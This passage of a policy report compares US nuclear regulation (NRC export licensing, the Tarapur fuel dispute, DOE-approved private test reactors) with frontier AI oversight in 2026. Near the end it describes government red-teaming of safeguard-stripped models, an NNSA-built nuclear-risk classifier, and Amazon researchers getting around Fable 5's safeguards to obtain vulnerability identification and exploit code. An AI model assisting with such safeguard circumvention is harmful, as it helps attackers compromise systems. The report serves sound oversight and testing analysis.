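Without extensions, the president could not step in until about six months after the application. Congress's 60 days can last much longer than 60 calendar days because breaks of more than three days do not count.

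President Carter's *Executive Order 12058* (Office of the Federal Register, 1978) divided the executive branch's part of this work among agencies on May 11, 1978. It gave the secretary of energy several duties concerning later requests under an agreement, such as requests to reprocess American fuel, and gave the secretary of commerce the president's duty to set procedures for dual-use goods. Carter kept the final decision on whether to overrule the NRC or waive full-scope safeguards, but the secretary of state was to prepare information and recommendations whenever the president considered doing either. This made the review of an NRC decision less independent, because the department that had already told the NRC to approve an export would also advise the president on whether to overrule it.

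The conditions were also easier to waive for some buyers than for others. The members of the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had not given the United States control over reprocessing, but the 1978 Act let exports to them continue for two years while the governments negotiated. After that, the president could extend the exception a year at a time. President Reagan's March 1988 order, in LegiStorm's *Nuclear Cooperation With EURATOM* (1988), lists eight earlier extensions.

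### Fuel for Tarapur

The Indian power station that the three groups had objected to was at Tarapur, near Bombay. American companies had built its two reactors, and the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply their fuel. IAEA inspectors could visit Tarapur but not some of India's other nuclear facilities.

The NRC made five decisions on exports to Tarapur between 1976 and 1980.

| Date | NRC decision | What happened next |
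|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | Approved fuel, with Gilinsky dissenting | The NRC issued the license |
| June 1977 | Approved fuel after a public hearing | The NRC issued the license |
| April 1978 | Split 2–2 on fuel | Carter authorized the export, and Congress let it go ahead |
| March 1979 | Approved fuel 3–2 | The NRC issued the license |
| May 1980 | Declined 4–0 to license fuel and parts | Carter authorized the exports, and the Senate narrowly let them go ahead |

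The 1978 case came up weeks after the new Act took effect. The NRC had one vacant seat, and its vote tied, so it could not make the required findings. Carter authorized the export in an order of April 27, reprinted by the customs information site CustomsMobile. Opponents in the House tried to stop the shipment of about seven tons of uranium. They argued that it would undermine American credibility on the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Uranium Export to India* (1978). The House rejected their resolution.

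The commission approved the next shipment in 1979, though Gilinsky and Bradford still dissented. Ahearne, who had joined the commission since the tie, voted with the majority. He was encouraged by India's new prime minister, Morarji Desai, who had promised not to authorize nuclear explosions.

By May 1980 the NRC had seven more applications for Tarapur, two for fuel and five for replacement parts. Desai had left office, and Indira Gandhi, who had been prime minister during the 1974 test, had returned to power. She would not rule out another "peaceful" test. Ahearne changed his vote because of this and because India had made no progress toward full-scope safeguards.

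The main legal dispute was about timing. Congress had given buyers a grace period before full-scope safeguards became mandatory. The requirement applied to any application filed after September 10, 1979, 18 months after the Act became law, and to earlier applications if the first export would take place on or after March 10, 1980. Both fuel applications were filed before September 1979, but neither shipment had left by March 1980.

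The State Department argued that the grace period still applied because India had reasonably expected to receive its licenses in time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected this reading in its *Memorandum and Order* (1980) because an application could then escape the condition for years if the executive branch was slow to process it. Congress had wanted the deadline to work like a "guillotine", a word the NRC took from testimony by State Department official Joseph Nye. The NRC's lawyers also noted that Nye had told two committees in 1978 that buyers would have to accept full-scope safeguards within two years.

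On May 16 the commissioners voted 4–0 to send all seven applications to the president. The fifth commissioner, Richard Kennedy, was absent but would have agreed, which probably explains why some accounts give the vote as 5–0. The NRC stressed that it was only reporting that it could not make the findings the law required, not recommending for or against the exports.

It also objected under section 127. India held that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India's promises would lapse and it could reprocess the American fuel it already had. Gilinsky put that fuel at 200 tons, containing more than a ton of plutonium. The administration could argue that another shipment would keep India to its promises. Gilinsky thought that promises India might drop after a break in supply did not meet the law's conditions, and that other countries would soon ask for the same exception.

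On May 9, before the NRC voted, the State Department announced that Carter was prepared to authorize the fuel export if the NRC did not approve it. Gilinsky complained that the announcement ignored the NRC's views "without regard to what these views might be".

Glenn opened two days of hearings on June 18, according to the U.S. Senate's *The Tarapur Nuclear Fuel Export Issue* (1980). The next day, Carter told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980) that he was authorizing the export of 39,718 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and the replacement parts. The Justice Department had advised that he could do so without deciding whether the grace period covered the fuel, so his order did not settle that question, on which all the commissioners had agreed.

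The House voted against the fuel shipments on September 18 by 298 to 98. By law, both chambers had to disapprove to block them, and on September 24 the Senate supported Carter by 48 to 46. If two of his supporters there had switched sides, Congress would have blocked the shipments. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a newspaper report that Carter had telephoned several undecided senators from Air Force One.

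Opponents sometimes overstated their case. The plutonium for India's bomb had come from the reactor supplied by Canada, but the League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* asserted that India had used earlier fuel shipments to make it. In *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (Carter 1980), the White House argued that the vote would support its talks on bringing all of India's nuclear facilities under inspection, but India did not agree to that. In 1982 the Reagan administration arranged for France to supply Tarapur instead, which ended the dispute over fuel and kept the inspectors there.

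### Congress's role after 1983

The 1978 Act let Congress stop an export by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but the president does not sign. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that a resolution blocking executive action has legal force only if it passes both chambers and goes to the president, who can veto it.

*The Effect of the Concurrent Resolution Provision of § 126(b)*, a legal memorandum released by the Knight First Amendment Institute, had reached the same conclusion about nuclear exports in particular. Congress could still stop an export by passing a law, but the president who authorized the export would presumably veto it, and each chamber would need a two-thirds majority to override. In 1980 opponents had that majority in the House. In the Senate they got 46 of the 94 votes cast, 17 fewer than they would have needed.

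Congress has corrected only some of the provisions. It changed section 123 in 1985 and section 129 in 2008 to require a joint resolution, which goes to the president. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* still refers to a concurrent resolution in section 128 and in the part of section 126 about overruling the NRC. If a court struck out only that wording, the president could overrule the NRC with little risk of being blocked by Congress. The court might instead strike down the president's power as well, on the ground that Congress would not have granted it without keeping a veto.

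The 1985 amendments also gave Congress stronger and more secure control. If the president exempts a 123 agreement from one of the usual requirements, the agreement cannot take effect until Congress approves it by law. Opponents can then block it with a simple majority in one chamber. Congress used a similar procedure for the agreement with India, which did not require full-scope safeguards, and approved it in 2008.

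### What the independent vote added

By September 1980 the NRC had not permanently stopped any export that the president wanted. In its answers to Glenn, it reported issuing more than 1,000 export licenses of all kinds in two years. It had sent eight applications to the president, all for Tarapur, and Carter authorized them all. It denied only one application, for highly enriched uranium for a research reactor in Tehran, and returned only one, for a valve for an Indian research center. The executive branch had declined to support either.

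These figures probably understate the NRC's influence. Some companies withdrew applications after officials warned them of problems. The NRC also reported that its questions had several times led the government to get better assurances that an export met the law. Its staff examined safeguards country by country, while the executive branch usually relied on the IAEA's general conclusion that no country had diverted a significant amount of material. The staff conceded that they often had very little detailed information about foreign plants.

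The Tarapur vote had a clearer effect. It forced Carter to defend the export in public and gave Congress a chance to stop it. Without the NRC's refusal, the State Department's reading of the grace period could have gone unchallenged inside the government. The NRC's staff had also examined how urgently India needed the fuel, and found that India had asked for a schedule that would keep its fuel factory running efficiently and that its reactors already had enough fuel to last until about the end of 1982.

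The NRC made less use of its strongest expertise. In May 1980 it approved the export of a Westinghouse reactor to the Philippines. Opponents had raised concerns about earthquakes at the site and the safety of Filipinos and 30,000 Americans living nearby. The commissioners decided to consider only effects on US territory and on areas that belong to no country, such as the oceans, so the government's best reactor safety experts did not judge whether the site was safe for people in the Philippines. Bradford dissented. A federal court upheld the decision in an opinion that approved of the NRC's deference to the executive branch on foreign policy (Environmental Law Reporter, 1981).

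Licensing could also be slow, though not always because of the NRC. The NRC dated the older of the two Tarapur fuel applications to November 1, 1977, while Carter dated it to September 1978. The executive branch gave its view in March 1979. The NRC then asked more questions, including some in August 1979 about India's change of leadership, and the State Department took almost nine months to answer them. The commissioners voted nine days after receiving the answer.

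The delay pushed the shipments past the March 1980 deadline, which created the main legal obstacle to them. It also gave India more reason to argue that the United States was an unreliable supplier, although it did not leave Tarapur short of fuel.

Exports took up some of the commissioners' time as well. Ahearne calculated that in the year after the 1978 Act, 38 percent of the official papers they received concerned international matters, including 23 percent on exports. Gilinsky and Bradford objected that most of these were routine notices, and that international matters had taken only 9.3 percent of the commission's meeting time over 23 months. Meeting time is the better measure, and it suggests the distraction from domestic safety was modest. Still, the commissioners were settling a divisive Tarapur case on March 23, 1979, five days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

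### Changes in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's May 2025 order that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rewrite its regulations also covers exports. As of March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed June 18 as the planned date for a final rule revising Part 110. According to a 2026 NRC press release, the aim is to streamline exports of reactor equipment and materials. The NRC can simplify its own procedures, but it cannot remove the conditions in sections 127 and 128 or the president's power to overrule it, because Congress wrote them into law.

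The Energy Department has more freedom over the technology transfers it authorizes itself. On May 14, 2026, it added Thailand to its list of generally authorized destinations under Part 810, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. American companies can now share most civilian reactor technology with Thailand without asking the department to approve each transfer. They would still need an NRC license to export a reactor or its fuel there.

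## Private test reactors approved by the Energy Department without an NRC license

DOE has always approved its own research reactors without the NRC. Since 2025 it has used the same authority for reactors that private companies design, pay for and hope to sell. Four such reactors started up in June and July 2026. Congress did not amend the 1974 Act to allow this, so the dispute is over whether the Act already allows it.

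### The orders of May 2025

President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power on May 23, 2025. One of them, Executive Order 14301, created a pilot program for privately built test reactors. Under the order, the secretary of energy "shall approve at least three reactors", with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. The Energy Department can therefore turn down a particular design, but it cannot easily conclude that fewer than three are safe enough.

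In Executive Order 14300, Trump directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to finish approvals of new reactor designs within 18 months, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026). When the orders came out, a review could take five years, according to Axios' *Trump nuclear orders aim to greatly speed reactor construction* (2025). The NRC also had to create a faster route for designs that DOE or the Defense Department had already tested, and to consider only the risks those departments had not addressed, according to Ponangi and Lutz's *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (2025). A third order required the Defense Department to have a reactor running on a military base by September 30, 2028.

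DOE opened the pilot program in June 2025 and chose 11 projects from 10 companies that August. It offered them no money but, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025), it did offer help in attracting private investors and "a fast track to an NRC license, and hence, commercialization".

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) describes four stages of approval. A company first signs a contract and a safety design agreement with DOE. It submits a preliminary safety analysis when the design is about half finished, and a final one when the design is complete. DOE then checks that the plant is ready and allows it to load fuel and start. DOE aims to review each safety document within 45 days. The company can begin construction well before the last stage.

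About 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed the designs. If a reviewer from the NRC raised a safety concern, DOE's procedures for resolving it applied instead of the NRC's. Each company also had a "Concierge Team" to speed up its application, and the team's members reported directly to the secretary of energy.

### Four reactors by July 4

| Reactor | Company | Reached criticality | Site |
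|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | June 4, 2026 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | June 18 | State-owned energy research site in Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | July 4 | Idaho National Laboratory |

Few people had expected this. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had predicted in late 2025 that only one or two reactors might meet the deadline. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, and Valar built its reactor inside a tentlike structure in the desert (Brumfiel, 2026, *Red, white and glowing blue*). Unity came through the pilot's follow-on program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which took on 13 more projects in August (Patel, 2026, *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad*).

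DOE described the Antares, Deployable and Aalo tests as "zero-power" demonstrations. In such a test, operators start a steady chain reaction but keep the power so low that the reactor makes almost no heat. They can check that the chain reaction begins about where their calculations predicted, and that the controls can hold it steady and stop it. Every new reactor must go through this step. It is fairly safe because very little radioactive material builds up in the fuel.

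For the same reason, the test leaves out most of what makes a power reactor dangerous. A reactor that has run only at zero power produces almost none of the decay heat that melted the core at Three Mile Island. Engineers cannot learn from such a test whether the cooling system works at full power, how the fuel and metal hold up under years of heat and radiation, or whether the plant can generate electricity.

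The Department of Energy (DOE) announced that the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". This overstates the result, because the test covered only operation at almost no power. In the same announcement, DOE acknowledged that commercial use would require further tests and an NRC license. Experts interviewed for *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) said that small reactors might still be years away from supplying much electricity.

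### Does the law require an NRC license?

Section 202 of the 1974 Act requires an NRC license for a new DOE demonstration reactor used to show that such a reactor is suitable for commercial use. DOE treats the pilot reactors as research. In *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026), the department claims authority under the Atomic Energy Act over research, development and demonstration, and leaves commercial deployment to the NRC. POWER Magazine's *DOE Pilot Program Targets Three Nuclear Test Reactors for 2026 Criticality* reports that DOE relies on the exemption for contractors working for the department's account. The law firm Foley & Lardner summarizes a further argument that running one of these reactors is research, not a commercial application, because nobody has yet shown that the designs work.

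Thirteen advocacy groups told the NRC in May 2026 that the program was illegal. Their filing, *Comments by Beyond Nuclear, Inc., Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2026), quotes DOE's web page, which describes the pilot as a way "to fast-track commercial licensing". It also points out that earlier companies with DOE funding had sought NRC licenses. TerraPower did so for its sodium-cooled power plant in Wyoming, and Kairos Power for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee. Hermes is the closer precedent because it will not produce electricity. But a company may want an NRC license even if the law doesn't require one, so these cases are better evidence of past practice than of what the law requires.

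It is also hard to see how the contractor exemption applies, since it covers work for DOE's account and the pilot companies pay for everything from design to decommissioning. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance suggests that DOE could keep the commercial use of the first reactor for its own account, in which case federal rules would govern any sale of the reactor's electricity. The alliance considers the issue of sales by the companies to third parties unresolved.

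DOE could perhaps argue that section 202 covers only the department's own facilities, not privately owned reactors, but Congress seems to have anticipated this. The Nuclear Energy Innovation Capabilities Act authorized a program for privately funded test reactors, and according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §16278*, the law still requires an NRC license for any reactor meant to show that it is fit for commercial use.

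Before the orders, in an April 2025 report for a House committee, the Idaho laboratory recommended that Congress delete the "other demonstration" reactors from section 202, or limit NRC licensing of DOE projects to those that sell electricity or other products commercially. It warned that uncertainty about the section could lead to lawsuits. It also argued that DOE approval would let the NRC save its staff for commercial designs and exports. The Breakthrough Institute's *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* argues that developers had no option between a laboratory model and a large demonstration plant that needed an expensive NRC license.

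The critics have the stronger legal argument about the program as a whole, because DOE recruited companies by promising to help them commercialize their designs. DOE's position is easier to defend for the tests so far. A zero-power run provides little evidence that a reactor would suit a utility, and the 1979 ruling on the Hanford waste tanks suggests that judges may accept an agency's stated purpose for a facility. DOE will find it harder to argue that these reactors are for research once they run at full power or sell electricity.

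No one appears to have sued over the pilot itself. The main lawsuit about jurisdiction over small reactors is against the NRC. Texas, Utah and Last Energy (one of the pilot companies) argue that the NRC has no authority to license some microreactors, according to Camacho (2025), in *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors*.

### DOE's rewritten safety directives

DOE also wrote new safety rules for the program. In January 2026, Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, revealed that the department had revised its internal orders and given them to the companies without telling the public. NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and found that DOE had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. The changes included:

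- **Security:** DOE replaced seven directives of more than 500 pages with one order of 23 pages. It dropped detailed requirements for firearms training, emergency drills and limits on guards' working hours.
- **Radiation:** Operators no longer have to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" below the legal limit. DOE also raised the dose to a worker that sets off an official accident investigation.
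- **Engineering:** Companies no longer have to put a named engineer in charge of understanding each critical safety system.
- **Waste water:** The old order prohibited radioactive discharges into public sewers, with limited exceptions. The new one states only that companies should avoid them.

Kathryn Huff, who ran DOE's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, thought the principle of keeping doses as low as possible was worth reconsidering, because many people in the industry found it too onerous. But she called the environmental changes a clear loosening and wanted the public to have a chance to discuss them. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists worried most about security, since several of the designs use uranium that is more highly enriched and might attract thieves. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, doubted that cutting the rules would even save time, because companies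 would be less sure how to comply.

DOE replied that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to speed up reviews while maintaining safety. The copies NPR saw were marked "Approved" on their covers. The department later posted the orders on a public website and told NPR so in February, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026).

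In April DOE gave a fuller defense. It said it had cut the steps before construction from 17 to 11, and that its process was still fundamentally similar to the NRC's. It also said it had kept the safety standards and removed details of how to meet them, such as fitness tests for guards. That is a fair description of some of the cuts, but DOE weakened the sewer standard itself.

### The October 2026 rule

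A company that wants to sell power from one of these designs will still need an NRC license. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants use earlier DOE or military approvals as part of their evidence.

The NRC already gave companies with unusual designs two ways to prove that their safety features work. They could use a combination of analysis, tests and operating experience, or test a prototype under normal conditions, sudden changes and specified accidents. Under the new rule, an applicant can also refer to a DOE or military approval if the design has been tested and has "demonstrated the ability to function safely".

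The NRC requires the applicant to explain how the earlier approval satisfies NRC regulations and to address any changes in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions. The law firm Orrick told developers in *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) that an earlier approval was no "blank check". For example, a company that tested a small reactor in the Idaho desert and then wanted to build a larger one near a town would have to show that the new plant was safe at that size and in that place.

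The NRC received 136 comments on its April proposal. The thirteen advocacy groups objected that the word "safely" was vague and might replace the legal standard of adequate protection, under which the NRC may not weigh costs. They also argued that the NRC would be accepting DOE's conclusions without checking them, which would let DOE's interest in promoting reactors affect commercial licensing. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), in response to comments the NRC added a statement that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement, along with examples of the information they could use.

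This answers the objection about the legal standard, at least on paper, but it does not settle how much testing is enough. A zero-power run should not be enough, because the NRC's existing requirements also cover accidents and long-term operation. But the NRC's staff will have to insist on those requirements while working to an 18-month deadline, under a presidential order not to revisit risks that DOE has already addressed. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) describes the NRC's November 23 guidance as covering only selected areas of the requirements.

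The rule also changes how the NRC learns about new technology. In 1974, the Senate committee expected the NRC to learn by licensing demonstration reactors. Under an October 2025 agreement with DOE, NRC staff can observe DOE's reviews and use its data. They may learn a lot this way, but they cannot require a company to run another test before it starts its reactor.

### Presidential control of the NRC

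How strictly the NRC applies the new rule will depend partly on how independent it is from the White House. It has become less independent since early 2025. That February, Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important regulations to the White House for review. Earlier presidents had exempted these agencies from such review. The NRC cites the order in its October rule.

The same order bars federal employees from adopting a legal interpretation that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's. NRC lawyers who believed section 202 covered a pilot reactor would therefore have trouble acting on that view if the attorney general disagreed.

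In June 2025 Trump fired Hanson, who was then a commissioner. Hanson said the president had given no cause, although the law requires one. The Supreme Court upheld a similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), but it has since become much more willing to let presidents fire such officials. In May 2025, three weeks before Hanson's removal, it let Trump keep fired members off two federal labor boards while their lawsuits continued. In December 2025 it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration asked it to overrule the 1935 decision. The NRC's protection depends heavily on the outcome, because a president who can fire FTC commissioners at will can probably fire NRC commissioners too.

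Trump also replaced the NRC's chairman in January 2026, and Ho Nieh now holds the post. Presidents may choose any commissioner as chairman, and the 1980 reorganization gave the chairman more power. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reported that Nieh defended the NRC's autonomy at an energy conference in June 2026. Nieh said the agency agreed with the administration about faster licensing but was not compromising on safety, and that it should not isolate itself from "the needs and interests of the country".

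Nieh has a point, since Congress has also told the NRC to work faster, and a regulator can speed up without approving unsafe plants. But a commissioner who wants to refuse a license now has to consider that Hanson was fired. The United States promised in the Convention on Nuclear Safety to keep an "effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Formally it still does, because the NRC has no reactor program. But if the president can fire the commissioners at will, the same person can press DOE to build reactors and the NRC to approve them.

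## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States in 2026

Frontier AI has no counterpart to the NRC. Private companies build the models, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead, and Congress has never required them to get a license before releasing one. Federal agencies test many of the models, but only with the companies' agreement. The government can still stop a release, as it did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after they came out.

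### Testing at the Commerce Department

The main civilian office for testing frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its present name in June 2025.

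CAISI made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

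Companies often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed. One common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and blocks the answer. These versions let testers measure what the model can do. Testers can then attack the protected version to see how hard it is to get the same help. Anthropic reports that giving government testers the full range of versions, along with its classifiers' scores, helped them find weaknesses faster.

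CAISI also leads a taskforce on national security risks. Its founding members included the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI needs these partners because some tests require secret information that its own staff do not handle.

### Nuclear tests and Restricted Data

To test whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right. Much of that knowledge is Restricted Data, so an accurate answer key would be classified, and a correct answer from the model might be too. The NNSA and the national laboratories have cleared weapons experts and secure computers, so they can run tests that a company or an ordinary civilian office cannot.

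The NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). That October, President Biden directed the NNSA to develop fast, systematic tests for nuclear and radiological risks, including classified tests that use Restricted Data.

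The NNSA then had to help Anthropic fix problems without revealing secrets. After a year of testing, it wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. The company used it to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly.

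Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. The result is promising, but the prompts were all clearly harmful or clearly harmless. In real use, the classifier also flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East.

The NNSA's limited computing infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats", according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems, is giving the NNSA $28.4 million, but the money must also cover wildfire monitoring and other emergency work.

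### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary system for giving the government early access to such models. The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the order, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. The order would apparently not cover a model that was unusually good at helping with nuclear or biological weapons but not at hacking.

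The NSA, the Treasury Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to design the framework for sharing models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only had to be consulted. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that this leaves the government's established model testers in a supporting role, and argues that CAISI should lead.

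Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. A public release could come later. The order names only "the Federal Government" as the recipient, so whether CAISI or the NNSA sees a particular model depends on the framework and on what the company agrees to.

Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order invokes no statute and that mandatory licensing would have required an existing legal power or a new law. But the disclaimer applied only to that section and did not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers under other laws, one of which the department used ten days later.

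### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat sharing technology with them as a "deemed export". It also applied to cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users'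 nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. If so, blocking Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. However, Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

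According to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people instead blamed Anthropic for sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military use of its models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. By contrast, the NRC had to explain publicly why it would not license the fuel for Tarapur.

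On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organizations, citing "significant progress" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). By then Anthropic was working on a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable's users regained access the next day.

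Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. This makes it unclear what part CAISI's judgment played in the department's decision to impose the ban.

Lutnick announced in his notice that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The two AI models had been subject to a federal license requirement for 18 days, though only for exports. In return for its removal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

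### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

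OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

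The administration cleared a wider launch on July 8. OpenAI had not received a legal order, but the Commerce Department had just shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. He makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by his think tank, the Center for American Progress, a liberal critic of Trump. He argues that no single step created such a system, but that several steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can use it. Conner warns that the president could use this power to reward allies and punish opponents, though he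 accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

Conner is right about the pressure on companies, but "licensing" suggests a more orderly system than the one that exists. A company that wants to run a reactor must apply to the NRC under rules it can read in advance. An AI company can still legally release a model without applying to anyone, but it cannot be sure the government will leave the model on the market. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe models, provided Congress sets out a transparent and fair process.

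Export controls are also an awkward way to block a model. They blocked Fable because Anthropic sold it worldwide and could not quickly separate American users from foreign ones. A company that could verify nationality might be able to keep a model running for Americans, including American criminals.

The voluntary framework might have made the system clearer, but the government has not published it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The administration refused to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document dated July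 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber test could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. The NRC also keeps parts of its security standards secret, but it publishes the procedure for getting a license. AI companies' competitors, customers and critics cannot read even the framework's basic rules.

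### Overlapping roles

The table shows who develops, promotes, tests and can block frontier models.

| Body | Develops | Promotes | Tests | Can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Yes | Yes | Yes, their own models | Only their own releases |
| Commerce Department | No | Yes, through an export program | Yes, through CAISI | Yes, through export controls |
| White House offices | No | Yes | No | Informally, by request |
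| NSA | Not commercial models | No | Yes, for cyber capabilities | No, but it decides which models are covered |
| NNSA | AI for its own work | No | Yes, for nuclear risks | No |

The Commerce Department has the most serious overlap because it promotes, tests and can block the same products. In July 2025 Trump ordered the secretary of commerce to create a program supporting exports of American AI (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). CAISI, the department's testing center, is also the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The department does not build models, so it has less of a stake in any one of them than the AEC had in its reactors. But its testers and export promoters answer to the same secretary, much as the AEC's regulators and reactor developers answered to the same commissioners.

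In June the department blocked two leading American models despite its interest in promotion. The ban may have hurt the department's export program. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI.

The NNSA has a milder conflict. It has sought partners to develop AI for its own work, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI models to study aging plutonium. The NNSA's laboratories therefore have some reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models the agency may test. CAISI also depends on the companies, which decide whether to give it a model. Anthropic has promised staff and computing power to support government testing.

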